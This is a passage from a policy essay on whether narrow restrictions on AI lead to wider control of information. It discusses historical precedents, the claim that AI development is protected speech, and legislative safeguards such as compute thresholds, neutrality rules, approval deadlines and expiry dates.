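| Atomic secrecy | Keep nuclear data secret, whoever produced it | To an article said to use public facts, but not to other sciences | No | Still in force |
| Encryption export controls | License code before export | Briefly to an academic paper, but not to printed books | Mostly, in 2000 | The government relaxed them after companies complained of lost customers |
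| Chinese chatbot registration | Assess and register public chatbots before launch | It extended existing controls on other media | No | Still in force |
| The June 2026 order | License foreign nationals' use of two AI models | No | Yes, on June 30, 2026 | Commerce lifted it after talks with Anthropic |

In these episodes, no narrow power over one technology grew into general control of information. The two broadest systems, England's and China's, belonged to governments that already practiced censorship. Atomic secrecy is the best evidence that such powers don't always spread, because it has lasted eighty years and physics is still mostly public.

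But atomic secrecy also gives the prediction some support. Mark and Scher have cited it as a precedent for restricting AI, and so, by Horowitz's account, has a White House official. No one has extended the atomic rules to AI, but two generations after Congress passed them, they have made a similar proposal easier to defend. The effects of an AI restriction may therefore take much longer to appear than the six months since the June order.

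The last column shows that no court ended any of these powers, which is less reassuring for people who expect judges to stop bad restrictions.

The table can't be used to estimate how often restrictions spread. None of its six did, but they were included because they produced a famous pamphlet, a lawsuit or a news story, not drawn at random from all restrictions on information. Suppose 10 of 200 restrictions spread, and historians write about 5 of those 10 and about 10 of the other 190. A third of the restrictions in the histories would then have spread, although the true rate was 5 per cent. Selection could just as easily make the rate look too low, since a restriction that spreads quietly may never reach a court.

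If a restriction doesn't lead to wider control, that doesn't prove the warning was mistaken. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, point out that a persuasive slippery slope argument can prevent the events it predicts. India's government withdrew its permission rule for AI models within two weeks of the protests, so nobody knows how officials would have used the rule if it had stayed in place. Volokh says his analysis "cries out for empirical research", but admits that such research is hard to do.

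### If everything about AI were speech

Some developers want courts to prevent one restriction from leading to wider control of information by ruling that AI development is expression. According to the R Street Institute, xAI argues in its case against Colorado that every stage of development is an expressive editorial judgment. This includes choosing the data, writing example answers, deciding which outputs to reward, and giving the finished model its standing instructions. The institute agrees that these choices are like a newspaper's.

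If a court fully accepted that a company makes protected editorial choices when it builds a model, the ruling could also extend to laws that weren't meant to restrict ideas. A privacy law might require the company to delete medical records from its training data, or a consumer law might require it to fix a model that gave wrong drug doses. Both laws would restrict editorial choices, so the company could challenge them as censorship.

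Critics compare this to *Lochner v. New York* (1905). In that case the Supreme Court struck down a New York law limiting bakers to ten hours' work a day and sixty a week, because it interfered with the freedom of bakers and their employers to make contracts. Judges used that freedom to strike down other laws on work and business until the Court gave up the approach in the late 1930s. Justice Stephen Breyer drew the comparison in his dissent in *Sorrell*, the case about doctors' prescriptions. He warned that the majority's view of free speech could revive *Lochner* by letting judges replace legislators' decisions about ordinary economic regulation with their own.

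There is some evidence that protection for speech expands. Volokh thinks it may have done so in the mid-twentieth century. Judges who had protected political argument found it hard to separate from entertainment, so they protected entertainment too, and then a good deal of sexual material. Rizzo and Whitman explain that this can happen because judges largely stop asking how much good or harm an activity does once they call it speech. This guards against excessive censorship but makes a slide towards too little regulation more likely.

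Both sides can therefore make slippery slope arguments. *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* even applies the argument to itself. If people are bad at keeping to distinctions, they will also fail to separate good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, so they should not use them at all. That conclusion goes too far, but it is a fair warning to anyone who notices only the slope that leads to the result they dislike.

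The usual reply to the *Lochner* comparison is that calling something speech doesn't make it immune from regulation. Salib and colleagues, who would apply intermediate scrutiny, note that the Supreme Court has accepted a wide range of government interests under that test, including preventing petty crime and keeping broadcast television available. They think it would allow a requirement to test models for weapons-making abilities but not a ban on AI criticizing the government.

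This is a good answer for rules on security and testing, and California's training-data law has survived so far, which supports it. But it doesn't answer xAI, which wants more than intermediate scrutiny, and it doesn't help much with a rule that a court may call content-based, such as the one about drug doses. The *Lochner* comparison is therefore a fair criticism of the claim that every stage of development is editorial, but a much less fair criticism of the claim that AI is a tool people use to speak.

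### Safeguards against spread

Legislators who want a restriction but fear it might lead to broader ones can write limits into it. Volokh argues that firm limits can make a modest law easier to pass, because its supporters worry less about the laws that might follow.

A published standard mainly keeps officials from reusing a statute for a new purpose. Rizzo and Whitman expect more slippage where a rule's terms are vague or where nobody has the information to apply them. The term "systemic risk" is vague. A test for whether a model could one day escape control may require information that nobody has, however carefully Congress words it.

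A threshold such as 10²⁶ operations avoids both faults but looks arbitrary. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a fourteen-day limit on experiments with human embryos, which is clear even though little changes between the fourteenth day and the fifteenth. Such limits hold only as long as people don't ask why the line isn't somewhere else. People will ask this about computing power, because better training methods make smaller runs more capable. A standard that also names the dangerous ability would give Congress a reason to stop lowering the threshold at some point.

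Requiring neutrality between viewpoints guards against this danger most directly, since it forbids officials to favor one side, whatever power they hold. The R Street Institute applies the principle both to Colorado's exemption for systems that promote diversity and to Trump's order against "woke AI". But neutrality permits some very broad restrictions, such as a law forbidding chatbots to discuss elections at all, because it would treat every party alike.

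A demand for equal treatment can also widen a rule. Volokh gives the example of a town that bans picketing outside homes but exempts labor disputes. If a court objects to the exemption, the town can comply by banning all picketing there. When EFF objected to the June order, it said that any rules on AI should be "evenhanded". Commerce could have met that demand by lifting the order or by restricting everybody.

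Short deadlines for approving a model limit an agency's leverage over the company. A company loses money every week it waits for approval, so it may agree to filter subjects that the statute doesn't cover. A deadline works only if missing it has consequences and officials can't pass the application to someone who has no deadline, as they could under the encryption rules. Automatic approval would be reckless for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. The *Freedman* rule for film censors is better here because it requires the government to go to a judge if it wants to keep refusing approval.

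Prompt court review also helps stop officials from applying a statute beyond its scope. Congress could make such review much easier to get in AI cases by removing the exemption that shields export decisions from most judicial review. But a hurried ruling for the government becomes a precedent, and Judge Warren's opinion might have done lasting harm if an appeals court had adopted it. A court can reduce this risk by deciding only whether the statute covers the order and leaving the constitutional question for a case with fuller evidence.

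An expiry date works best against an agency that would otherwise continue out of habit. Supporters must win another vote to keep the restriction, so opponents don't have to organise a repeal. Both England's press licensing and Maryland's film board ended when legislators let them lapse. But Parliament had renewed press licensing several times before 1695, and a renewal that nobody notices is the kind of small change that Volokh worries about. Expiry doesn't erase information already collected, so a law that created a register of chips would also have to order its deletion to keep the next government from inheriting the list.

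None of these limits does much about public attitudes. To address those, Volokh suggests that opponents bargain for a sound evaluation while the original law is still being debated and they have some power to insist on it. For example, a law capping computing power could specify in advance which test results would show that its threshold was too low, and require someone other than the agency's staff to collect them.
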